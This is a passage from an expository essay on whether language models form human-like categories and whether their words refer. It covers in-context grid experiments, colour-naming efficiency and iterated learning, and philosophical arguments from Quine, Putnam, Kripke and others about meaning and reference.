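Attention can do more than choose between a word's existing meanings. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave familiar words a role unrelated to their usual meanings. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved around the grid at random, each time to a word directly beside, above or below the last one, and listed the words they reached. They gave Llama 3.1 8B only this list, without the grid, and had it predict the next word.

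To see where Llama placed each word, the researchers averaged the model's representations of that word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. As the prompt grew, the plotted words moved into the shape of the grid. When the researchers arranged the words on a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were still fairly close at layer 6, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

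Park and colleagues measured the fit by adding up the squared distances between the representations of neighbouring words:

*E* = Σ ‖**h**ᵢ − **h**ⱼ‖², taken over all neighbouring pairs *i* and *j*

Suppose "apple" is next to "car" on a line, and "car" is next to "bird". If their representations are at 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbors add up to 1 + 1 = 2. If the representations of "car" and "bird" swap places, the total rises to 4 + 1 = 5. In Llama, the total reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. It never reached zero, so the words had not collapsed to a single point.

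The old meaning was harder to displace when the words already formed a pattern. Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The usual ring from Monday to Sunday remained in the two strongest directions of Llama's representations, while the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Yet with enough context, Llama's predictions followed the scrambled order, so the strongest pattern in a model's representations does not always control its predictions.

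If a category were simply a region of a model's space, the experiment would show that a few pages of text can move words in and out of it, even after training. But the prompt doesn't change the weights or the embeddings, and a new conversation starts without the grid. A defender of fixed categories can also say that the model kept its concept of an apple and temporarily used the word as a label for something else, much as someone who names office rooms after fruit still knows what an apple is. That seems right, but if so, a word's position doesn't always reveal the concept behind it.

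The model may not have inferred that there was a grid. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) reports an argument by Andy Arditi that the result can be explained by induction heads alone, which are parts of the attention mechanism that find earlier occurrences of the current word and copy what followed them. If a word's representation takes in some information from the words that recently appeared beside it, the representations of neighbouring words will become more alike, and a grid can form without any such inference.

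Kowalyshyn and colleagues think that copying explains only part of the result. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring that used the same 16 words, and found both shapes in Llama's representations, in separate directions. They argue that copying alone would have blended the two. They also moved a late representation from a prompt about one shape into a prompt about the other. The predictions switched almost completely to the first shape, even for neighbouring words that had never appeared together in the second prompt.

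The experiment shows that the representations affect Llama's predictions, but it doesn't show how Llama formed them. The transplanted representation came from a prompt that may well have contained those pairs, so Llama could have copied them before the transplant. The ring's score on the paper's own measure of fit also worsened as the prompt grew, from 0.785 to 0.828 (lower is better), although the plots looked more like a ring.

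Models have trouble using the new arrangement for anything other than continuing the walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the effect in three sizes of Gemma 3 and in OLMo 2. The models reliably named a valid neighbour when they only had to continue the walk, but struggled when the same walk appeared in a user's message and they had to begin a reply. Their representations of the words fitted the grid about equally well in both cases.

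A second task used a rule, such as replacing each word with the one two squares below it, which the models had to learn from a few examples. They got about 40 per cent right on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, some models got more than 75 per cent right, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. The words' representations also fitted the grid less well during the examples than during the walk that came before them. Lepori and colleagues found that leading reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, succeeded only some of the time. We would expect a person who had learned a new meaning for "apple" to use it in more than one exercise, so what the models learned from the grid may be too shallow to count as a new meaning.

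### Is there a meaning before the context?

Philosophers were arguing about how context affects meaning long before transformers existed. John Searle pointed out that someone told to cut the grass who stabs it with a knife has misunderstood, and so has someone told to cut a cake who runs a lawnmower over it. The word "cut" doesn't seem to determine which kind of cutting is wanted. Radical contextualists conclude that the interpretation of any sentence can vary with the context. Semantic minimalists reply that words have stable meanings, that only a few, such as "I" and "here", depend on context, and that people know how to cut grass from their general knowledge about lawns.

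Nefdt (2023), in *Are machines radically contextualist?*, argues that meaning in neural networks is best interpreted as radically contextualist. Transformers appear to fit this view, since they give every word, not only words like "here", a new representation in every passage. But Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that they don't fully fit it, because each of these representations starts from an embedding that is the same in every passage. He treats this embedding as the kind of standing meaning that minimalists want, which context then adjusts. The result is a third position, in which every word has a stable meaning and is also sensitive to context.

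Grindrod assumes that a model's vectors are interpretations of words, which many philosophers would deny. He adds that the comparison is useful even if the vectors are not interpretations, because a model can show how such a system might work. For example, Herman Cappelen and Ernest Lepore have argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. A machine that worked in a radically contextualist way and still did some of what communication requires would be evidence against their argument.

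The embedding is certainly stable, since "apple" has the same one in a recipe as it does on the grid, but it is an odd sort of meaning. In the invented model, "bank" starts at (1, 1), halfway between money and water, and no speaker means that by the word. A minimalist would want two standing meanings, one for each kind of bank. A rare word that the software splits into several tokens has no embedding of its own, although it presumably has a meaning.

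The trained weights define a rule for turning a word and its context into a representation. That whole rule is a better candidate for what stays fixed. It is definite, and it covers fruit, grids and both kinds of bank. It gives each use of a word a position but doesn't group the uses into senses, so someone still has to decide which positions count as the same meaning.

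## Do models draw category boundaries where people do?

People group things, and uses of a word, into categories, so we can compare their groupings with a model's. This helps test whether text alone determines category boundaries, because people also learn from experience, such as eating olives or walking on carpets. If text isn't enough, a model trained only on text should differ from people wherever they rely on something other than text. It should agree with them even there, given enough evidence, if the boundaries are the same for every learner.

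Agreement in other places is weaker evidence, because people used their own categories when they wrote the training text, and a model may match those categories only because it has copied them.

### Objects from their descriptions

A single word is a poor test for a concept, since "bat" can mean an animal or a club. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, used descriptions instead. Each prompt gave example descriptions with their matching words, then a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for the model to name. The main model was a version of Llama 3 70B trained only to predict text. On objects from the THINGS database, it gave exactly the right word 79.5 per cent of the time after one example and 89.5 per cent after 24.

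The researchers then compared the model's representation of each description with people's judgements. To test categories, they averaged the representations of each category's members and assigned each object to the category with the nearest average. This put 90.6 per cent of objects in the category that people had chosen, compared with 77.9 per cent for fastText. The representations also predicted how people rated things on 52 scales, such as the speed of animals, with a median correlation of 0.82.

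The model did worse when people had judged pictures. In one task, people looked at three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's representations led to the same choice 52.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33.3 per cent, and because people sometimes disagree, the best possible score was about 67.7 per cent. The model was most often wrong when people had relied on colour or texture, as the open view predicts. Xu and colleagues point out that people born blind also differ markedly from sighted people in what they know about colour, so the gap may come from lacking sight rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

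But a model could judge similarity differently from people and still draw the same category boundaries, just as two people can disagree about whether a lemon is more like a banana or a lime and still agree that all three are fruit. The category result could instead overstate agreement, because the method calculated its averages from people's own groupings. It shows that human categories fit neatly into the model's space, but not that the model would have divided the space that way without those groupings.

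### Finding the groups without labels

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, gave their grouping procedure less help, supplying the number of categories but no labels. They collected 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg, and took vectors for them from more than 40 models with up to 72 billion weights. They grouped the vectors by *k*-means, which divides points into a chosen number of clusters so that each point lies close to its cluster's average.

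Adjusted mutual information measures how well two groupings match, from 0 if they agree no more than chance to 1 if they are identical. Compared with people's categories, the models' embeddings averaged about 0.45, and representations from each model's best layer reached about 0.55. Larger models had no clear advantage. A version of BERT with 340 million weights scored 0.60, and even word2vec did about as well as many recent models. The broad categories therefore seem to be among the easiest things to learn from word statistics. Part of the mismatch may come from items like bookends, which people don't classify consistently either.

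The models matched people's judgments of typicality much less well. For each item, such as "robin", Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its vector and the vector for its category's name, "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. They conclude that language models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss their internal structure.

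Cosine similarity may be as much to blame as the models, since it can differ even between models that make identical predictions. The results on the 52 scales in the study by Xu and colleagues suggest that a model has a good deal of graded knowledge, which the right prompt and method can bring out. Neither study asked the models directly how typical a robin is.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by adding its complexity to its distortion. Complexity is the information an item's group gives about which item it is, and distortion is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their group. Lower totals count as more efficient, and the models' clusters always scored lower than the human categories.

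This comparison favours the models' clusters because *k*-means chooses them by minimizing distortion. Suppose a robin, a sparrow, a bat, a dog and a cow lie at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line. *K*-means puts the bat with the birds, for a distortion of 0.5. People put it with the mammals, which raises the distortion to 7.7. Both groupings have one group of two and one of three, so their complexity is the same. The human grouping looks inefficient only because it follows ancestry instead of position. A chatbot can still say that bats are mammals, so the clusters in a model's space need not be the categories it uses when it answers.

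### Unlikely, impossible and nonsensical

People also sort events into categories. Chilling a drink with ice is ordinary, chilling it with snow is unusual, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is nonsensical. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) found in *Shades of Zero* that people distinguish impossible events from nonsensical ones even though they rate the likelihood of both as close to zero. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain the distinction.

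Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for these categories inside language models. For each pair of categories, such as improbable and impossible, they took pairs of sentences with one from each category. They subtracted one sentence's representation at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction. They then classified new pairs of sentences by checking which sentence lay further along that direction.

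In models with at least 2 billion weights, the directions separated the categories at least as well as the probability of the sentence did, and sometimes much better. This held for three other sets of sentences, some designed to mislead. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense made of related words, whereas "funded by the traveler" is only unlikely. The broadest distinctions formed first during training, as in the networks of Saxe and colleagues. Models separated nonsense from everything else early, and the improbable from the impossible last.

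The researchers then tested whether the directions could predict disagreement between people. They measured each sentence's position along three directions and fitted a formula to predict from these positions what share of people would choose each category. They predicted the answers for each sentence with a formula fitted only to the other sentences. These predictions were better than those based on sentence probability, both for the shares and for how divided people were. The table shows examples for Gemma 2 9B that the researchers selected as illustrations.

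| Someone is about to… | People who said it was possible | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| clean a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| stay awake for 5 years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

Randy Gardner, a Californian teenager, stayed awake for eleven days in the 1960s, so about half the participants were wrong about five days. The split in both people and model therefore doesn't show that the category has a fuzzy boundary, because a model can reproduce people's uncertainty about a category even when the category itself is clear-cut.

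Lepori and colleagues also used expert labels to find the directions and people's answers to fit the formula, so the boundaries still came from people. The study is nevertheless good evidence that models contain the graded information needed to draw those boundaries.

### Colour words as a compromise

Colour is a better case for studying where boundaries come from because languages divide the same range of colours differently. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name 330 colour samples. The languages differ in how many colour words they have and where each word stops applying, though some patterns recur.

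Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain both the variety and the patterns by a trade-off. A language with few colour words is easy to use but tells the listener little, and one with many words is informative but costly. The information bottleneck is a mathematical version of this trade-off. An efficient vocabulary makes the following quantity as small as possible:

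complexity − β × accuracy

Complexity is the number of bits a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. Accuracy is the number of bits it carries about the actual colour, and β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

Suppose people talk about crimson, scarlet, navy and cobalt equally often. They perceive colours imprecisely, so a speaker who sees crimson gives it a probability of three quarters and scarlet one quarter, and likewise for the other colours. Four possible vocabularies compare as follows.

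| Vocabulary | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| One word for the reds, one for the blues | 1 | 1 |
| One word for crimson and navy, one for scarlet and cobalt | 1 | 0.19 |
| Four words | 2 | 1.19 |

The second and third vocabularies are equally complex, but the one that groups similar colours is about five times as accurate. Going from those two words to four doubles the complexity and adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, because speakers can barely tell the similar shades apart. Of these four vocabularies, the red and blue one is best when β is between 1 and about 5.3, the four-word one is best above that, and the mixed one is never best.

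Zaslavsky and colleagues found that real colour vocabularies come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, and that varying β, the weight given to accuracy, accounts for much of the difference between languages. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the account beyond colour.

If this is right, colour categories are neither fixed nor arbitrary. No language has the correct set, but human eyesight and the need to communicate rule out nearly every way of dividing the colours. A defender of fixed categories could say that the trade-off itself is fixed, but would then have to give up the claim that the boundaries are the same for everyone.

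### Vocabularies that start out random

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, asked whether language models would develop efficient colour vocabularies on their own. They first had 39 models name the 330 colours in English, mostly from numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue (RGB). Many did surprisingly badly, though Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers.

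The main experiment used four models that had done well. Each model was given colours labelled at random with invented words, such as "tovo" and "feglu", with an average of six examples per word. The prompt presented the colours as numbers, called them "features" and never mentioned colour. The model then labelled all 330 colours. A random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation, which was the same model with a fresh prompt, and this continued for up to thirteen generations. The procedure copied a 2013 experiment by Jing Xu, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths, in which people passed on colour words in the same way.

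Such chains can reveal what a learner tends towards. Suppose there are two possible vocabularies, a tidy one that gives similar colours the same name and a scattered one. Before seeing any examples, learners give the tidy one a probability of 80 per cent and the scattered one 20 per cent. Each set of examples points to the vocabulary it came from three quarters of the time. If learners choose between the two with the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives, a chain that starts out scattered has a 66 per cent chance of being tidy after one generation and 78 per cent after two. The chance settles at 80 per cent, the learners' original preference, whichever vocabulary came first. Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that this happens in general for learners who follow Bayes' rule and share the same preferences, conditions that language models may not meet.

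The vocabularies started out random but quickly became more efficient and more like those of human languages, mostly within about four generations. Gemini's ranged from simple to complex, much like those of real languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen ended up with simpler ones.

The range of Gemini's vocabularies is more impressive than their efficiency, because efficiency alone is an easy standard to meet. A vocabulary with one word for everything is perfectly efficient when β is below 1, and in a test of four smaller models, 19 of 20 chains ended with such a vocabulary. Repeated copying can also reduce the variety in language. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that rare grammatical constructions are especially vulnerable to being lost when text passes repeatedly through language models.

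Imel and Zaslavsky also compared the models with a simple rule that gives each colour the label of the nearest example. With fourteen words, Gemini's vocabularies were more efficient and more human-like than the rule's, but the other models matched human languages less well than the rule. Even Gemini was unstable in this condition, and it only occasionally passed a check of whether it could recover the labels in its prompt.

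### Inherited or discovered?

The invented words prevented the models from repeating English colour names, but the models could still draw on what they had read. Web pages often list RGB values next to colour names, so a model might recognise three numbers between 0 and 1 as a colour without being told. When Imel and Zaslavsky switched to CIELAB, a less familiar set of coordinates designed to match how people see differences between colours, even the best models struggled to name colours in English. If the models were relying only on a general bias towards efficient categories, coordinates closer to human vision should have helped.

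A second test used circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. Such circles have no everyday names. Gemini again developed compact categories, but only when it saw pictures of the circles. The task was too difficult for it when it was given pairs of numbers instead. This test gives only modest support to the idea of a general bias, because it covered one model with four labels and the researchers didn't measure how efficient the categories were.

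Networks that have never read human text avoid the problem of inheritance more completely. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) had neural networks learn colour words from earlier generations and use them to communicate. The networks arrived at efficient vocabularies similar to human ones, but neither learning from earlier generations nor communication was enough by itself. This makes it more likely that Gemini's success with transmission alone depended on something it had already learned, perhaps from human language.

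Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality and Systematicity Emerge from Iterated Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, studied transmission between generations of networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, like those Saxe and colleagues used. Each generation learned from the labels the previous one produced. Over several generations, the labels became more compositional, meaning that parts of a label stood for parts of what it described, as "red" and "square" do in "red square". One generation was not enough, even if its training stopped at the best possible moment.

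An earlier version of the work, *A Linear Network Theory of Iterated Learning* (2024), reports that transmission is effective only in networks with more than one layer. The equations of Saxe and colleagues suggest this is because the extra layer makes a network learn strong patterns well before weak ones, so a deep network that stops training early passes on only the strong patterns.

The networks' training data contained no human categories, but the researchers chose data with regularities like those of language, which the networks could learn. The networks also needed an extremely large data set before they ignored features that don't generalise, which Jarvis and colleagues call "weak systematic generalization". Because the networks are so simple, the same mechanism might operate in language models, but this result doesn't show that it does.

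For categories like furniture, a cleaner test would be to train a language model on text without the sentences that state or list category members, then check whether it classes bookends as furniture. Karkada and colleagues did something similar for the months by erasing cells in a table of counts. If the model still grouped sofas with tables, it could not have copied the grouping from a list, but it could have learned it from the way people write about sofas and tables, which human categories have also shaped.

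## Does text settle what words refer to?

Even if a model classes olives as fruit and bookends as furniture exactly as people do, it may still be unclear whether its word "olive" stands for olives. Philosophers call the relation between a word and what it stands for "reference." If Fodor was right that something outside the learner fixes a category, a model has that category only if something connects its words or representations to the things in it. For a model trained only on text, text would have to provide that connection. Several twentieth-century arguments, most of them about people, suggest that text settles much less about reference than one might expect.

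### Rabbits and rabbit parts

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Both are present whenever a rabbit is, so a speaker who meant any of the three would say "gavagai" on the same occasions.

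Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could point first at the ears and then at the tail and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But the linguist must first translate the local word for "same". If that word means "belongs with", a speaker who is talking about rabbit parts will also say yes. The linguist can always keep an odd translation of one word by changing how other words are translated.

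Quine expected any sensible linguist to choose "rabbit" as the translation, but under his claim of indeterminacy, no fact makes this choice correct. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) make the weaker claim that language underdetermines meaning, and conclude that people and AI systems need shared concepts as well as a shared language. If Carey is right that children have an innate concept of an object, then that concept inclines speakers to take the word to refer to whole rabbits. Quine could still ask what makes that innate concept a concept of rabbits and not of their parts.

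### Shifting every referent at once

Hilary Putnam reinterpreted a whole language at once in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). Suppose the world contains only a cat (*a*), a dog (*b*) and a carpet (*c*), and a small language has two names, "cat" and "dog", and one verb, "chases". We can reinterpret this language by replacing *a* with *b*, *b* with *c* and *c* with *a* in what each word applies to.

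| Word | Usual interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| cat | *a* | *b* |
| dog | *b* | *c* |
| chases | holds only of (*a*, *b*) | holds only of (*b*, *c*) |

"Cat chases dog" is true under both interpretations, because "chases" always applies to the pair of things named, in that order, and "Dog chases cat" is false under both. "Something chases dog" is also true under both, though the chaser is the cat in the first and the dog in the second. Every other sentence, however complex, keeps its truth value too, because what the names refer to and what the verb applies to change together. But "cat" now names the dog, and "dog" names the carpet. There are six ways to arrange three things, including the original, and about 2.4 quintillion ways to arrange twenty.

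More text can't remove this problem, because Putnam's shift changes only which things words stand for, not the words or the relations between them. Every text therefore fits just as well as before, including text where words like "ski" and "beach" can distinguish January from July in a model's ring of months.

The shifted interpretation matches the usual one in the actual world, but it might not in other situations. If the cat had never chased the dog, "cat chases dog" would be false on the usual interpretation, but the list in the table would still make it true. Putnam answered this objection by reinterpreting the sentence "A cat is on a mat". In situations where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, as in the actual world, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where some cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual referents. In all other situations,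 "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks, and no cherry is ever on a quark, so the sentence is false. The reinterpreted sentence is therefore true in exactly the same situations as the original, even though "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world.

### How much does structure fix?

The mathematician Max Newman had made a related objection in 1928. Bertrand Russell held that we know only the structure of the physical world, not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that any collection of things can have any structure, provided there are enough of them. For example, we can number twelve carpets and define "follows" by a list, so that carpet 2 follows carpet 1 and so on, until carpet 1 follows carpet 12. The carpets then form a ring under this relation. So someone who claims only that some relation arranges some things in a ring of twelve is claiming little more than that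 there are twelve things.

The circle of months in a language model has the same structure as the calendar, but also as the carpets. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the match between a model and the world isn't trivial, because the measure of distance between vectors (the cosine) is fixed and people can recognise the relations.

This is a fair reply to the charge that the match is worthless. People didn't choose the order of the months to fit the vectors, so finding that order in a model is a real discovery. But two models can make identical predictions and have different cosines, so the measure is less fixed than Søgaard suggests. And the people who recognise the relations already have words that refer to months, so their recognition doesn't explain what makes the model's vectors stand for months rather than something else.

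### Finite use

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out a different problem, which he found in Wittgenstein's later work. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. In that case she should have answered 5. All her past answers fit both operations, so they can't show which one she meant.

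The same construction works for categories. Kripke defined a "tabair" as a table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is there. Someone who has never been to the tower has used "table" in a way that fits tabairs just as well as tables.

Anyone can run a language model on 68 + 57 and see what it does, but the output doesn't settle whether the model is adding or computing quus. Kripke pointed out that a disposition determines only what a speaker will answer, not what she ought to answer. If the model outputs 5, it may have computed quus correctly or made a mistake in addition. With a pocket calculator, we decide what counts as a malfunction by what its designers intended. Nobody at an AI company wrote down a rule for "table", so the designers' intentions are much less help with a language model.

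### Causes and natural properties

The best-known answer to what fixes reference came from Kripke and Putnam in the 1970s. In Kripke's version, someone first gives a thing its name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But they were talking about different liquids, because their use of the word came from contact with different liquids. Speakers can also rely on experts, so someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms with the word "elm".

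On this view, the word "cat" can't refer to cherries, because its history leads back to cats. But Putnam later argued that such a theory of reference doesn't answer his own argument. He called the claim that words refer to whatever caused their use "just more theory", because it adds one more sentence to our description of the world, and we can reinterpret "caused" along with every other word.

The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that an interpretation has to fit the actual causes, not just make our sentence about causes come out true. A locked door keeps people out whatever anyone takes the word "locked" to mean. This seems right, but it leaves open which constraint is correct. Causal history alone can't settle what "cat" refers to, because every cat that influenced the use of the word was also a mammal and a collection of cat parts.

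Lewis himself proposed that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that the things that have them really are alike. On his view, the best interpretation of a language fits how people use it and, as far as possible, gives its words natural referents. "Chases" therefore refers to ordinary chasing rather than the shifted relation, which is an arbitrary list of pairs. For the same reason, "plus" refers to addition rather than quus, and "table" refers to tables rather than tabairs.

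If Lewis is right, categories in the world help to fix what words refer to, which is close to what a defender of fixed categories wants. They might do so even for a model trained only on text, since a category's naturalness doesn't depend on the speaker having seen anything. But Lewis's proposal works better for "gold" than for "furniture", since a boundary that includes bookends seems no more natural than one that leaves them out. Lewis also has to explain why our words should refer to natural properties when nobody intends them to.

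### The octopus and the postage stamp

These arguments reappeared in the debate about language models, where opinion is divided. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone cannot settle what words refer to. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers in their place. It has never seen a coconut or anything else the messages are about. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and they conclude that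 nobody can learn it from the form of the messages alone.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus in their thought experiment to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions. The octopus may therefore pass as a castaway indefinitely, and whether its messages mean anything must depend on something other than their quality.

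John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining himself in a room, following written instructions to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, replies that neural networks now do things Searle thought were special to brains, such as recognising faces easily. This counts against some of Searle's beliefs about brains, but a program's ability to recognise faces doesn't show that its symbols mean anything.

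Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that meaning depends on reference. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", though there is nothing to point to. They also understand "postage stamp" without knowing every possible referent. We can imagine stamps made of glass, too small to see, or made out of scent by intelligent ants. These stamps share a role, which is to be bought and attached to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. Piantadosi and Hill hold that a concept's meaning consists mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as "payment" and "letter". They think a model can learn these relations from text because the relations between people's concepts helped to produce the text, just as scientists can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them.

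Conceptual roles explain well how a model can know so much about coconuts, but Putnam's shift leaves those roles unchanged. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a similar objection about the word "and". An electronic AND-gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. If 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false", this is the logical rule for "and", but the digits could equally stand for high and low voltage. If 0 stands for "true" and 1 for "false", the same gate follows the rule for "or". So the pattern alone doesn't give the digits a meaning.

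Piantadosi and Hill can accept some of this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not others. On their view, the octopus knows a lot about the meaning of "coconut" but not what a coconut looks like. However, the relations between words don't settle which things a word covers, and we need to know that to tell whether a model shares our category of coconuts. Because those relations involve so many other beliefs, this account also inherits meaning holism's difficulty in saying when two concepts are the same.

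### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply the causal theory to models. They imagine Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads a sentence claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete. Luke texts this to a friend. His message is false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved it. The name in his message therefore refers to Peano, even though Luke's only substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the name wouldn't refer to anyone.

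Unlike the ants, Luke belongs to a community whose use of "Peano" goes back to the man himself. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's training text has the same kind of history, whether or not the model can detect it. This directly answers the claim that form can't determine reference, because models never receive form without that history.

They don't claim to have shown that models refer. Whether models refer depends on whether they belong to the speech community in the right way, which may require them to intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does. Kripke thought such an intention was necessary. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using the name to refer to the emperor.

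Borrowed reference also can't be more definite than its source. If people's use of "furniture" doesn't settle whether the word covers bookends, that remains unsettled for a model that borrows the word from them. Mandelkern and Linzen add that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which could make its reference even less definite.

The same reasoning applies to words a model uses about itself. If a model outputs "I am in pain", the word "pain" may well refer to pain, but the sentence can still be false, as Luke's was. Inherited reference would not be evidence that the model feels anything.

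### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have the intentions needed to mean anything by their words. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she said something false, even though a cricket bat is stuck there. So what she meant by "bat" depends partly on her intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the same is true of all words, because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. If models lack such intentions, their outputs mean nothing, and readers supply a meaning by treating the outputs as if a competent speaker had written them.

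Sita meets their standard for an intention if she has two separate concepts, one for each kind of bat, and one of them explains why she spoke. She needn't think about the rules of English.

However, one of their main reasons for thinking models fall short is weak. They claim that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is intended. That is true of the embedding, but not of the representations that attention produces from it in context. If a model had different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and one of those states led it to output the word, it would come close to meeting their standard. They also argue that a system trained only to predict tokens can have beliefs only about tokens. But a system can learn about other things, such as the time of year, because they help with its task.

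Their more interesting case is a language they call English\*, which has the grammar of English but completely different meanings. They think a model trained on English\* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. If so, the weights alone don't settle what the words refer to. We should expect this on the causal theory, because a person on Earth and a person on Twin Earth could have identical brains and still refer to different liquids. The example shows that reference depends on something outside the model, but the model's words could still refer to things.

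### Two worlds with the same text

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers a "semi-formal proof" that models can't understand language. He treats a language as a one-to-one pairing of concepts with words, plus the probability of each word after each context. He imagines two communities, such as humans and intelligent ants, whose worlds are so different that they share no concepts. Their languages still have the same number of concepts, the same words and nearly the same probabilities. A model learns only the words and the probabilities, which don't determine which community's concepts the words stand for. Nissani concludes that the model's words are detached from all meaning.

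The one-to-one pairing doesn't hold in English, where most words have several related senses, though a more complicated version of the argument might allow for that. A bigger problem is that Nissani asserts without argument that models learn no concepts. Models are trained only to output probabilities, but a model may form concepts because they help it predict well, and whether it does is part of what he set out to prove.

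The matching probabilities are also doubtful. Nissani defends them with the maxim "what exists, is possible". But our probabilities exist in a community that has our concepts, and he says himself that they result partly from those concepts and the relations between them. Their existence doesn't show that a community with none of our concepts could have the same probabilities, though it may be possible. To produce our text, the ants would need twelve things in a cycle, other things that come and go with them as skiing and beaches do with our months, and so on for the whole vocabulary.

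Putnam's argument would serve Nissani better because it needs no second world. But it would also apply to people. Nissani exempts them because he says they have concepts, without explaining what ties those concepts to things. His last step fails in any case, because a model's inability to tell two sets of concepts apart doesn't show that its words refer to neither. Before modern chemistry, nobody could tell water from XYZ, and "water" still referred to water.

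### Giving internal states a job

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a different kind of answer, based on what a model's internal states are for. They start from a problem that Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary will find each word explained in more Chinese words. Harnad thought that connecting words to the senses would solve the problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière disagree, because linking "dog" to an image of a dog only connects one representation to another, and we would still have to explain what makes the image stand for dogs.

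Coelho Mollo and Millière's solution draws on theories that explain what a representation is about by its function. On such theories, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection or learning gave it that function. The heart's function, for example, is to pump blood rather than make noise, because pumping explains why animals have hearts. Human feedback could similarly give a model's internal states functions that involve the world. If people reward correct answers about rivers, training may preserve a state because it carries information about rivers. They conclude that some models trained with human feedback can refer to the world even if those models have never processed an image.

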